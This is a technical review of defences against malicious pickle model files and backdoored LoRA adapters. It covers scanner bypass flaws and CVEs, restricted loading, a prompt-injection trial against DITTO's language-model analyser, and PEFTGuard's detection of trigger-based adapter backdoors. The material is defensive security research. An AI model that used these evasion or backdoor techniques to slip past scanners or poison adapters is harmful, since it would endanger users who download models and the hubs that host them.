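JFrog found three flaws that could have let malicious files evade PickleScan, and its maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September 2025. The piwheels release page, *picklescan*, lists nine more versions between November 2025 and March 2026. PickleScan had 40 releases in all from September 2022, more than half of them after the start of 2025.

Some later releases closed further gaps. GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026), a 3 March entry in a database of software flaws, lists at least seven modules in Python's standard library that can run commands or code directly and that version 1.0.3 did not block. PickleScan would have reported no problems in a malicious file that used one of them. Version 1.0.4 came out the day before the entry, so it probably contains the fix. It also fixes a separate way around one of the blocked functions, according to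 AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)*. Version 1.0.4 was still the latest release as of June 2026.

After three and a half years of work, PickleScan's list still had seven gaps in its coverage of the standard library, which should be the easy part because its contents are public and come with every copy of Python. The packages that people install alongside PyTorch contain far more functions, and new versions keep adding others. In an experiment, Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face, using an import that it has not disclosed, and the hub's scanners did not detect it. The file could replace the model with another one from the internet.

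A list of allowed names avoids this race, since a new dangerous function is blocked until someone approves it. But the code that applies the list can also fail. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026) describes a bug in Fickling's general safety check, which combines a list of forbidden names with a list of allowed ones. One part of the program marked every import as already reported, so the part that checked for allowed names skipped them all. The check was in effect using only its forbidden names, and it could label a file "likely safe" and then load it. The bug affected versions up to 0.1.11 and was fixed in 0.1.12.

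Users would have had trouble spotting the fault, because a check that has stopped working gives the same result as one that finds nothing wrong. A simple precaution is to keep a harmless test pickle with an import that the list should reject, and scan it after every update.

### Whether list-based scanning is worth it

PickleScan's strongest advantage is speed. At the rate it reached on the researchers' laptop, one machine could scan a million files in about two and a half days, not counting downloads. ModelShield, which has to run each model, would need 142 days at its median speed. PickleScan also never executes the file, so a hub can scan strangers' uploads without setting up an isolated machine.

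PickleScan's results are also fairly easy to explain, because it names the import that triggered the warning and a user can look that name up. Qin and colleagues complain that the warning gives no context, and they are right that `getattr` on its own tells a user very little. Their paper describes an adapter repository, `knalin55/CUNI_FT-CROSS-LoRA`, in which a file uses `getattr` to look up two fixed training options of the kind stored in `training_args.bin`. All three scanners flagged it. Their own scanner, DITTO, also examines how a file uses each import, which takes about four seconds per file.

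Malicious files are rare, so even a scanner that catches all of them can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub holds 10,000 pickle files and five of them are malicious. A scanner that flags 22.8% of harmless files would raise about 2,280 false alarms, so even if it caught all five attacks, roughly one warning in 450 would be real. On PickleBench, where almost one file in eleven is malicious, about three-quarters of PickleScan's alarms were still false. People who see that many false alarms will stop reading the warnings, which JFrog fears will happen with strict lists.

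Still, a "dangerous" grade for `exec` or `eval` in a weight file is good evidence of an attack. Even a scanner that catches only obvious attacks makes attackers work harder, and many of the malicious uploads found so far were fairly crude. The weaknesses of lists are mainly a reason not to trust a clean result, and they give little reason to ignore a specific warning.

Choosing between the designs is easier for adapters than for models in general, because adapter weight files need very few imports. A user can allow those and reject everything else with few false alarms, and nobody has to keep a list of every dangerous function in Python. The training-settings file that often comes with an adapter would fail this test, but users can leave it out of the download.

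JFrog advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. This rule would have kept the seven attack files that no scanner could read from reaching users. It would also have removed less than 2% of the harmless files in the audit with either PickleScan or Fickling, but almost a third with ModelScan.

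## Scanners that follow the whole file: DITTO and SafePickle

PickleScan can report that a file imports `getattr`, but not what the file does with it. Two scanners from 2026 use more of the file's contents. DITTO, which Qin and colleagues released in October, works out what a pickle's instructions would do and has a language model judge whether that looks like an attack. SafePickle, which came out in February, counts how often each opcode occurs and gives the counts to a classifier trained on files known to be harmless or malicious.

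### How DITTO reads a file

DITTO first finds the pickle by calling the function a user would call, such as PyTorch's `torch.load`, and letting it unpack the file. When that function passes the pickle stream on for loading, DITTO intercepts the stream before any of it can run. DITTO can therefore read any packaging that the real library can open. The other scanners use their own unpacking code, which failed on seven of the audit's attack files.

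DITTO supports six loading functions and chooses one from the file's extension unless the user names one. Extensions are unreliable, so users should probably name the function they intend to use. The real library still handles the untrusted file, though not its pickle instructions. Qin and colleagues assume that the library is trustworthy, but a bug in its unpacking code could expose the scanning machine to attack, so it makes sense to run DITTO in an isolated container.

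DITTO then works through the stream with its own imitation of the stack machine. It carries out the routine opcodes, which put numbers, text and containers on the stack. Where an opcode would import, call or alter something sensitive, DITTO puts a placeholder on the stack instead. Each placeholder has a number and a note of the operation and inputs that produced it, including any earlier placeholders. For example, placeholder 7 might be the result of calling placeholder 4 with a certain piece of text.

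DITTO uses PyTorch's list of imports it considers safe to decide which imports need a closer look. An import that is not on the list stays in the record, but its absence from the list does not count against the file. DITTO also tracks changes to Python's registry of numbered objects, which two of the audit's attack files used to reach a dangerous function without naming it in an import. It links the registry change to the later import by number, so the record shows how the file reached the function.

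A full record averages 2,995 steps on the paper's test files, and most of them are routine rebuilding. DITTO starts from the sensitive steps, follows their references backwards, and drops every step it doesn't reach, which leaves 404 on average. For the malicious model `coryhardman/bsidesSF-gordon-ramsey`, this cut 258 steps to two, which import `eval` and use it on a string of code.

The shortened record goes to a language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. Qin and colleagues tell it that loading a harmless model should only call functions that rebuild the model's structure and weights, and that any other action is malicious. For each risky import, the language model has to describe how the file uses it and on what, and mark the intention as benign, malicious or uncertain. It then gives an overall verdict of "likely benign" or "likely malicious", with reasons. The user also gets the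 shortened record and can check the verdict against it.

### One import with two uses

Like the YOLO files in the audit, the `Ultralytics/YOLO11` files use `getattr` to fetch a method of the model's detection layer. The method, `forward`, runs the layer, and nothing in the files then accesses the disk, the network or another program.

A malicious file could use the same import to fetch a function that runs operating system commands, and then call it. A scanner that looks only at names gives both files the same warning, but DITTO's record makes them easy to tell apart, because it shows whether the result of `getattr` becomes part of a neural network or is called with a shell command.

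Other imports have the same problem. `functools.partial` fixes some of a function's arguments in advance, and `ecmwf/aifs-single-2.0` uses it to set up its layers. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling flagged this harmless model. DITTO passed both this model and the YOLO11 model.

### Results on PickleBench

The DITTO paper's PickleBench combines two collections. The first contains the 706 harmless files from the audit and nine attack files that Qin and colleagues built. The second, the PickleBall paper's collection, supplies 253 harmless and 83 malicious files. One of those 253 was originally labeled malicious, but Qin and colleagues and Ali and Case both found that label to be wrong.

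DITTO read all 1,051 files and caught all 92 malicious ones in each of three runs. It raised 20 false alarms over the three runs, a false-positive rate of 0.7%.

Qin and colleagues summarise results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged files that are really malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the scanner flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

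F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. In an average run DITTO flagged about 99 files, 92 of them malicious, so its precision was 0.93 and its recall was 1. Its F1 averaged 0.966 over the three runs. The figure of 0.996 in one of the paper's summaries is a misprint. The best existing scanner, ModelScan, scored 0.776, but that score leaves out the 218 files that ModelScan could not read. Nine of those were malicious, and counting them as misses would lower the score to about 0.74.

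Qin and colleagues examined the 20 false alarms by hand. In seven, the language model's verdict contradicted its reasoning. It found nothing malicious in one NVIDIA file but still answered "likely malicious". In the other 13, the record lacked enough information to rule out an attack, for instance because a saved array was in an unusual state, and the model chose the cautious answer. Asking the model a second time might remove many of the seven contradictions but would probably do little for the other 13.

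### What the parts contribute and cost

Qin and colleagues also ran DITTO without shortening the record, and with two other language models as the analyser.

| Version | False alarms (of 959) | Missed attacks (of 92) | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO as released | 7 | 0 | 0.966 | 4.2 |
| With the full record | 50 | 0 | 0.785 | 6.8 |
| With GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 | 0.830 | 1.5 |
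| With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.1 |

Shortening the record matters more for accuracy than for speed. With the full record, DITTO raised seven times as many false alarms and failed to finish eight files. Some full records are too long. The longest was about 11 million tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads), compared with about 196,000 for the longest shortened record.

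Changing the analyser had a larger effect on missed attacks. With GPT-4.1-nano as the analyser, DITTO classified 24 malicious files as harmless. They were obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message. ModelShield had raised no alarm on similar files because they do no damage. These were still errors by DITTO's own standard, because Qin and colleagues had told the analyser to treat any action beyond rebuilding the model as malicious. Anyone who changes the analyser, or whose provider updates it, would need to repeat the test.

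The analyser also accounts for 96% of the running time. Producing the record takes 0.17 seconds, about as long as a PickleScan check. At 4.2 seconds per file, one machine working on one file at a time would need about 49 days for a million files. PickleScan would need two and a half days, and ModelShield about 206, based on its average of 17.8 seconds per model, which is well above its median. A hub could shorten the 49 days by sending many requests to the analyser at once.

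By default, DITTO sends the shortened record to an outside company that hosts the language model. This hardly matters for a public download, but a company scanning its own unpublished models should check what the host does with the data, as Qin and colleagues advise.

### SafePickle: counting instructions

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) uses much less information. It lists a file's opcodes with `pickletools` and calculates what percentage of the total each one makes up. The result is a row of percentages with a column for each opcode. The harmless `print` file in the first section had five opcodes, each used once, so its row would contain five entries of 20%. The row leaves out names, arguments and the order of the opcodes, so replacing `print` with `exec` would not change it.

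Counting opcodes can still work, probably because many malicious uploads are built differently from real models. A real model's pickle repeats the same few opcodes for every tensor, often hundreds of times. A file made only to run a command is short, so the call makes up a large share of its opcodes.

Ohayon and colleagues collected 727 pickle files from Hugging Face, translated each into ordinary Python code without running it, and labelled 648 as harmless and 79 as malicious. They trained several classifiers on the percentages, and a random forest did best. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data.

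On the team's own data, the random forest caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.92% of the harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 90.01%, compared with 19.15% for PickleScan. The first two percentages fit a test set of only 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, with two missed attacks and four false alarms. Those counts give an F1 of 82% for malicious files and 98% for harmless files, and the published 90.01% matches the average of the two. PickleScan's score covers malicious files alone, so the comparison favours SafePickle.

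Ohayon and colleagues then tested the same classifier on the PickleBall paper's collection. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but also flagged 39.2% of the harmless ones. When they trained a random forest on that collection as well, it flagged only 3.9% of the harmless files. Evidently, not everything the classifier had learned about the files in its own collection carried over.

They report an F1 of 81.22% for the outside test and stress that this beats the 76.09% of PickleBall, a restricted loader. However, PickleScan scored 86.79% on the same collection. The 81.22% is also hard to reproduce. By their count, the collection has 82 malicious and 255 harmless files. With those counts, the two error rates give an F1 of about 59% for malicious files, or about 67% averaged over both classes.

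SafePickle caught all 14 test files designed to defeat scanners. Nine used unusual packaging, and five were samples of real malware, four of them from the nullifAI incident. The fifth malware sample had an import list typical of an ordinary model, so it helped that SafePickle ignores names. But the test included no harmless files in the same packaging, so it's unclear whether the classifier recognised attacks or would flag anything unusual.

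Ohayon and colleagues report that the whole process takes under a millisecond per file. But their fastest classifier took 0.016 milliseconds, which is too short to open a model file and list its opcodes, so the timings probably cover only the classifier's calculation. The full process should still be fast, since it resembles what PickleScan does. The team published its data but not its code, which is proprietary.

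### Why rare attacks make small error rates costly

If a hub scans 100,000 pickle files and 1 in 10,000 is malicious, 10 files are malicious and 99,990 are harmless. At PickleScan's 25.1% false-positive rate in the audit, the hub would get about 25,100 false alarms, compared with about 700 at DITTO's 0.7%. The table adds SafePickle, on the assumption that each scanner detects attacks as often as it did in its tests.

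| Scanner and test | False-positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught (of 10) | Alarms per real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan, audit | 25.1% | 25,100 | 10 | about 2,500 |
| SafePickle, own data | 3.1% | 3,100 | about 9 | about 350 |
| SafePickle, outside data | 39.2% | 39,200 | about 9 | about 4,200 |
| DITTO, PickleBench | 0.7% | 700 | 10 | 71 |

If a reviewer needs one minute per alarm, checking PickleScan's alarms would take more than ten working weeks, and checking DITTO's would take about 12 hours. Even so, 70 of every 71 DITTO alarms would be false. With the same error rates, DITTO's F1 would fall from 0.966 on PickleBench to about 0.03 here, because attacks are far more common in PickleBench. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists ignoring this difference, the "base rate fallacy", among the common mistakes in evaluating detectors.

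The assumed rate is roughly in line with what researchers have found. Zhao and colleagues found about 1.3 malicious models per 10,000. Ali and Case found 41 among the 105,000 they scanned on Hugging Face, or about 4 per 10,000, although few of those were real malware. Both totals include models with no pickle file, so the rate among pickles alone is probably higher. At a higher rate, a larger share of a scanner's alarms would be real. Ali and Case's sample of 10,000 models contained eight malicious ones. DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms on that sample if its 0.7% false-alarm rate held there, compared with 557 for the four scanners together.

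The Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers publish Python software, has already faced this problem. It introduced automatic malware checks in 2020 and turned them off two years later. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) draws on interviews with two PyPI maintainers and an academic researcher. The maintainers considered even a 0.01% false-positive rate too high, and were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. A company like Hugging Face can presumably spend more time than volunteers, but 700 false alarms per 100,000 files would still be a burden.

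A more recent PyPI detector achieved much lower rates. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tuned it to a false-positive rate of 0.1% and ran it on 91,949 packages over 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about 2.2 false alarms. The ratio was this good partly because malicious packages were more common there, at about 1 in 1,000.

PickleBench is too small to show whether DITTO could reach such a rate. With Gemini as the analyser, DITTO raised no false alarms on 959 harmless files, but a scanner that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless files would have about a 5% chance of the same result. At that rate, it would raise about 300 false alarms on 100,000 harmless files. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless files with no false alarms.

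### Weaknesses in the tests

Each team built the main test set for its own tool. Qin and colleagues used the audit files to find where existing scanners fail, designed DITTO to fix those failures, and then included the same files in PickleBench. They also invented two of the attacks. This isn't improper, but DITTO would probably do somewhat worse on files its designers had never seen, as SafePickle did.

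The malicious samples are also few. SafePickle's main result rests on 16 malicious files, and PickleBench has 92. The PickleBench files are not a random sample of all attacks, since most come from one collection and many are harmless demonstrations. Even if they were, catching every one would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. Running DITTO three times on the same files tests whether the language model is consistent but adds no new attacks.

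Results for the rival scanners depend heavily on who runs them. On the PickleBall paper's collection, ModelScan flagged 16 of 252 harmless files in Ali and Case's test and every harmless file in Ohayon and colleagues' test. Fickling caught two of 84 malicious files in Ali and Case's test and 88% in Ohayon and colleagues'. Some of this may come from different versions, but a tool that flags 6% of harmless files in one test and all of them in another was probably set up wrongly in one of the tests. A new scanner's own error rates are therefore more reliable than its lead over older scanners.

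Neither team tested its tool properly against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts, and Ohayon and colleagues leave this for future work. When Montaruli and colleagues rewrote malicious packages so that the code looked different but did the same thing, 87% got past several existing detectors. Adding rewritten packages to the training data made their own detector 2.5 times as robust. Since SafePickle uses only proportions, it would probably have difficulty detecting a few harmful instructions among thousands of ordinary ones.

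DITTO has a different weakness, because its analyser reads text the attacker may have written. Qin and colleagues tried one file containing a note that told the analyser to ignore warnings, and DITTO still identified the attack. A single trial is little evidence, and they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. The record does not depend on the language model's judgement, so a human reviewer could still find the attack there, but only if something prompted them to look.

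DITTO's record can also be wrong if its imitation of the stack machine differs from the real one. This is a realistic concern, because *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) found 14 new cases in which Python's three official pickle implementations differ.

Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, 19 did nothing harmful until a program used the loaded model. DITTO would still record an unfamiliar import in such a file, but its analyser would have to judge a function before anything had called it.

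## Restricted loading: PyTorch's weights-only mode and PickleBall

A scanner checks a file before loading, but the ordinary pickle loader then executes whatever the file contains. If the scanner misses malicious code, nothing else protects the user. A restricted loader opens the file without scanning it first, but can fetch only the functions and classes on an allowlist, so malicious code usually can't get the functions it needs.

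Restricted loaders avoid a common weakness of scanners, which can handle a file differently from the real loader. The nullifAI files and seven of the audit's attack files escaped detection this way. A restricted loader checks each instruction just before carrying it out, so this mismatch can't occur. Breaking the pickle stream after the payload doesn't help an attacker either, because loading has already stopped at the forbidden import.

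Restricted loading also blocks harmless models that use imports that aren't on the allowed list. How often this happens depends mostly on the list. PyTorch uses the same list for all models, while PickleBall, a research tool from 2025, builds a separate list for each library.

### How the weights-only mode works

PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has a setting called `weights_only`. With the setting on, PyTorch replaces Python's pickle loader with its own, more limited version of the stack machine. Comments in the source code of PyTorch give the main differences:

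- When a file names an import, the loader looks for the name in a fixed table of approved objects, and stops with an error if it isn't there.
- BUILD works only on tensors, `Parameter` objects (tensors that training adjusts) and `OrderedDict` objects.
- APPEND and APPENDS, the opcodes that add items to an existing object, work only on lists.

The table holds what PyTorch needs to rebuild a dictionary of tensors, including the tensor class, the storage and number types, the `torch._utils._rebuild` functions, `Parameter` and `OrderedDict`. It contains all three imports found in an ordinary pickled adapter.

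If a file names `exec`, the loader doesn't find it on its allowlist and stops before the function reaches the stack, so the REDUCE instruction that would have called it never runs. A file also can't run a module's top-level code by importing the module, because the restricted loader can't import anything new while it reads a file, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*.

PyTorch recommends saving only a model's "state dict", a dictionary of its tensors, and these files should load in weights-only mode. Some older files contain the entire model object, including references to the Python classes that define its layers. These fail to load, and PyTorch's documentation recommends turning the mode off for them, which brings back all the risks of ordinary pickle.

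### From an option to the default

PyTorch added the `weights_only` setting in version 1.13, in late 2022. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* left it off by default, so it protected only people who knew about it. PyTorch began warning in version 2.4 that the default would change. On the project's developer forum, mikaylagawarecki's *BC-Breaking Change* then announced that the mode would be on by default in the nightly test builds and from version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) released on 29 January 2025. Kellas and colleagues date the new default to November 2024, but that was when it reached the test builds.

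A library can still override PyTorch's weights-only default by passing `weights_only=False`, and the default doesn't apply if the program supplies its own pickle module.

When the mode rejects a file, the error message gives the user two options. The user can turn the mode off, which the message says "will likely succeed" but can let the file run arbitrary code, or add the rejected import to the approved list. The message advises doing either only if the user trusts the source of the file.

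A harmless model with an unusual import produces the same kind of message as a file that names `exec`. Turning the mode off is the first option listed and the easiest, so someone who only wants the model to work may well choose it. Approving one import is much safer if the user knows what the function does. PyTorch also lets a program approve an import temporarily, so that the approval doesn't carry over to the next file.

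Defenders can avoid making this decision in a hurry by checking a file's imports before loading it. PyTorch's `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` function lists the imports that are not yet on the allowlist. For an adapter's weight file, the result should be empty. The function can miss types that a file builds while it loads, such as some number types from NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. In those cases the loader still stops with an error, which delays the user but doesn't reduce protection.

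### How many models it rejects

Kellas and colleagues measured how often PyTorch's default list is too short. They took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 repositories in their survey that offered models only as pickles. They used Fickling to trace each file's imports without running the file, then compared the imports with the list. This worked for 1,426 repositories, of which 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that the weights-only mode would reject. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

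Only 36 different imports caused all these rejections. A few from NumPy and Hugging Face's transformers library caused most of them, and the rest came from smaller libraries. Adding a few imports to the list would therefore let many more files load, if PyTorch's developers judged those imports safe.

The 15.4% may overstate the inconvenience, because counting by file extension would include training-settings files such as `training_args.bin`, which import names from transformers. Some of the 219 repositories may have loadable weights next to a settings file that weights-only mode rejects.

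Because weights-only mode rejects some existing models, some library maintainers turn it off inside their own loading functions. Users of these libraries then get the unrestricted loader even with the latest version of PyTorch, with no obvious sign of it.

Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 turns on weights-only mode for every call to `torch.load`, including calls in other people's libraries, whatever setting the call itself uses. Some models will stop loading, but the user then knows which ones depended on the unrestricted loader.

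### Flaws in the restricted loader

The mode has had serious bugs. *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes one that let a file run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only=True`. Version 2.6.0 fixed the bug and had been out for 11 weeks when the entry appeared in April 2025.

Another flaw became public in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) reports that a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory during restricted loading, which might let an attacker run code. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 2.10.0 as the first fixed version.

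This kind of flaw is harder to rule out, because a list of approved imports does not control what the approved functions do with bad data. An October 2025 revision of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* had already warned that memory corruption might still be possible. In its example, a file loads normally but contains a tensor of faulty positions. If the user's own program later builds another tensor from those positions, it may read or write outside its allocated memory. The revision adds that the mode does not protect against denial of service from files that crash a program or exhaust its resources.

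In July 2026, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun reported in *ShadowPickle* that some malicious files had passed the weights-only mode. They planned to disclose their findings to PyTorch, which does not appear to have published a response.

Weights-only mode is still a reasonable choice despite these problems, though they are a reason to keep PyTorch up to date. A file can run code through ordinary pickle with a few standard instructions, whereas the two database entries describe bugs that PyTorch has fixed.

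### How PickleBall builds its list

A benign model needs only the functions and classes that rebuild it. The program that trained the model would show which ones those are, but publishers rarely share it. PickleBall instead reads the definition of the model's class in the library's source code, which is usually public. From that definition it derives a policy with one list of imports a file may fetch and a much shorter list of functions it may call.

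It keeps a queue of classes to examine, starting with the model's own class, and applies one of two rules to each:

1. Some classes have a method called `__reduce__`, in which the programmer specifies a function for rebuilding the object and the arguments to give it. PickleBall adds that function to both lists, and adds the types of the arguments to the queue.
2. If a class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class to the list of allowed imports. It then adds the class's subclasses, and the types of all its attributes, to the queue.

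Each class enters the queue only once, so the process must end. Kellas and colleagues illustrate the process with a small made-up library. Its `Model` class has one attribute, `weights`, of type `Tensor`, whose `__reduce__` method names a function for reading weights from a file.

| Class examined | What PickleBall finds | Addition to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| `Model` | no `__reduce__` method; one attribute of type `Tensor` | the file may import `Model` |
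| `Tensor` | a `__reduce__` method that names `read_weights_to_tensor`, with a file name as its argument | the file may import and call `read_weights_to_tensor` |

The file name is plain text and needs no import, so the analysis stops there. A model from this library that tries to import `exec` would violate the policy, even though PickleBall has no list of dangerous functions.

PickleBall enforces the policy with a modified copy of Python's pickle loader. It lets REDUCE call only the functions on the shorter list, and it stops BUILD from changing the names Python uses to identify functions and classes, so a file can't disguise one as another. It also drops support for two old opcodes and for Python's registry of numbered objects, so the two attack files in the October 2026 audit that relied on the registry should fail.

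This analysis is imprecise because Python programmers don't have to declare what type of object an attribute holds, and can add attributes to an object later. A policy can therefore omit something that a benign model uses. To allow for this, PickleBall replaces a forbidden import with an inert placeholder and continues loading, and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. A model can then load even if some unimportant part of it is missing.

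### A flair model as an example

Flair is a library for analysing text. Its model `ner-english-fast`, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in English sentences, has more than a million downloads. The model's documentation says to load it with flair's `SequenceTagger.load` function. Flair models use imports that PyTorch's weights-only mode does not allow by default, so this function turns that mode off.

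That leaves the user relying on the scanner. Hugging Face warns on the model's page that some imports in the file are suspicious and need attention. Kellas and colleagues found the model harmless, but only after going through its operations and checking them against flair's source code, which few people would do before every download.

PickleBall does something similar automatically. For flair, it produced a policy that allows 1,186 imports and lets a file call 62 of them. The flair models in the test used only 34 imports and called six. The policy still lacked some imports that the models contained, so PickleBall created 17 placeholders. Most stood for leftovers from training that aren't needed to use the model, such as the settings of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusted the weights) and output file paths.

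PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, including `ner-english-fast`, and each of the 17 gave the same output as with the ordinary loader. The other model failed because a placeholder was used during loading. The weights-only mode loaded none of the 18.

A model with placeholders might work on one test sentence and fail on others, so Kellas and colleagues ran the models that had loaded from flair and three other libraries on larger test sets. No model raised a security error, and the results matched those from the ordinary loader.

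### Results on 336 models

The full test covered 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for the weights-only mode. Neither let any of the malicious models run its payload.

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
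| PyAnnote (speech) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

PickleBall outperforms the weights-only mode only on four libraries whose models that mode can't load, where PickleBall loaded 46 of 95 models. On the other 12 libraries, it gained no models and lost two compared with the weights-only mode. The two totals therefore depend heavily on how many models the researchers took from each library. The mix of libraries also explains why the weights-only mode rejected 37.7% of the harmless models here but affected only 15.4% of repositories in the earlier sample.

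PickleBall's perfect score on malicious files came from a fairly easy test. Most of the files call something like `eval` or an operating system command, which no policy for rebuilding a model would include. One of the 84 was harmless and mislabelled. None came from an attacker trying to get past PickleBall. Its policies leave such an attacker some room, because they allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports per library, while the models used between three and 63.

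Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do harm by combining permitted functions or giving them unexpected arguments. In their made-up library, for example, `read_weights_to_tensor` would presumably open whatever file the pickle named. They knew of no real attack like this. The separate list of functions that a file may call limits the danger, since it had at most 64 entries for any library.

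PickleBall is fast enough for practical use. Building a policy took a median of 14 seconds on a laptop, and a library's maintainers could do it once per release and distribute the result. Enforcing the policy added 2.6% to loading time on average, with a median of 0.42 milliseconds. However, Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with the version of pickle written in Python, and programs normally use a faster one written in C. The slowdown in practice is probably larger than 2.6%, but still a small fraction of a second.

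### Why 51 harmless models failed

Forty-four of the 51 failures were YOLO models (eight of the 12 YOLOv5 models and 36 of the 51 YOLOv11 models). Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent naming. For example, one policy allowed `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, while the model file used the name `models.common.Conv` for the same class. Treating the two names as one should be an easy fix.

Qin and colleagues instead blame the YOLOv11 failures on customised or potentially harmful imports, such as `getattr`. Both explanations may be right, since a file can have both problems, but the second problem would be much harder to solve because a safe policy would also have to control the arguments to `getattr`.

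The other seven failures had three causes:

- One flair model and three PyAnnote models used training details that someone had added to the model object after creating it, so the class definition did not mention them.
- Two MeloTTS models loaded without trouble, but then opened another pickle file when they ran, and that file needed an import outside the policy.
- One PyAnnote model used a class from an older version of the library, which the current source code keeps only as an empty shell.

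The MeloTTS failures are arguably the system working properly, because a policy for one model shouldn't give a different file permission to run code.

PickleBall also needs more preparation than PyTorch's mode. The user has to know which library and class a model belongs to. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each, before the analysis tool could read it properly. They expect better tools to remove this step, but for now PickleBall suits library maintainers better than people who just want to try a model.

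### Loading adapters safely

Adapters are easy to load in restricted mode because their three usual imports are all on PyTorch's allowlist. In the PickleBall test, weights-only mode loaded all 50 models that had only three imports, which came from six libraries. These were full models, but their pickles have the same simple structure as an adapter's. An adapter weight file that fails in weights-only mode is therefore suspicious, and turning the mode off to load it would be a mistake.

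Restricted loading does nothing against a backdoor in the weights, and Kellas and colleagues explicitly leave such attacks out of PickleBall's scope.

Hugging Face's PEFT library has its own wrapper around `torch.load` that applies safe loading, but a flaw disclosed in August 2026 showed that two of its modules did not use it. OSV's *CVE-2026-71281* (2026) lists the modules for LoRA-GA and CorDA, two ways of choosing an adapter's starting values before training. Both modules can save intermediate results in a cache file and reload them later. They opened these files with a plain call to `torch.load`, so a malicious cache file that was shared or downloaded could run code. The entry rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

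The danger depends on the version of PyTorch, which the entry doesn't mention. The entry says that `torch.load` without `weights_only=True` executes the whole pickle, but `weights_only=True` has been the default since version 2.6. If the two modules leave the setting out, as the entry suggests, the flaw mainly affects people who use older versions of PyTorch or have changed the default. It should also affect people who train adapters more than people who only use finished ones, because the cache files are part of the training setup.

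The entry lists every PEFT release up to 0.19.1 as affected. On 7 August 2026, two days after publication, it listed no fixed version. Users don't have to wait for one, because the environment variable that forces weights-only mode also covers these two modules. They should use PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, which fixes the restricted loader's own two flaws. Cache files are easy to avoid, since anyone training an adapter can compute their own instead of downloading someone else's.

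## PEFTGuard: a classifier trained on poisoned adapters

A backdoored safetensors adapter contains no malicious code for scanners to detect or restricted loaders to block. ModelShield would not detect it either, because a poisoned adapter triggers the same system calls as a clean one. The file is also the right size for its rank, and its digest matches the one the attacker published.

Trying the adapter out doesn't help much either. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of harmless and backdoored adapters and compared their accuracy on ordinary inputs. On IMDB, a task where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, the harmless adapters averaged 97.0% and the backdoored ones between 96.0% and 97.3%, depending on the attack. When the trigger was present, the backdoored adapters gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 94% of the time.

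### What a hub doesn't know

Hubs usually can't search an adapter's training data for poisoned examples because they rarely have that data, as Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. Running the adapter and watching for strange answers is also difficult because the hub doesn't know which trigger to try. If the trigger is a pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 900 million possible pairs, and a machine that tried 100 a second would need about 104 days to check one adapter.

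Sun and colleagues tested one attack triggered by a certain sentence structure and another triggered by a biblical style of writing, rather than by particular words. The number of adapters adds to the problem. They report that Hugging Face had just over 10,000 in January 2024, and public hubs now hold hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026).

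PEFTGuard, which Sun and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, is a classifier trained on adapters known to be harmless or backdoored, so someone has to make those adapters first. It uses only an adapter's weights. It doesn't run the model and needs no trigger or training data from the uploader.

### PADBench, the set of labelled adapters

Sun and colleagues made 13,300 adapters, 5,900 harmless and 7,400 backdoored, and published them as PADBench. The set covers nine base models and five PEFT methods (LoRA and four variants). Most combinations have 250 harmless and 250 backdoored adapters, each trained on its own random sample of the task's data.

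Three of the tasks have a clear right answer: IMDB, AG News (sorting news items by topic) and SQuAD (answering questions about a passage). For IMDB and AG News, the researchers used four published attacks:

- InsertSent uses a fixed sentence as the trigger.
- RIPPLES uses a rare word.
- Syntactic uses a sentence structure.
- StyleBkd uses a style of writing.

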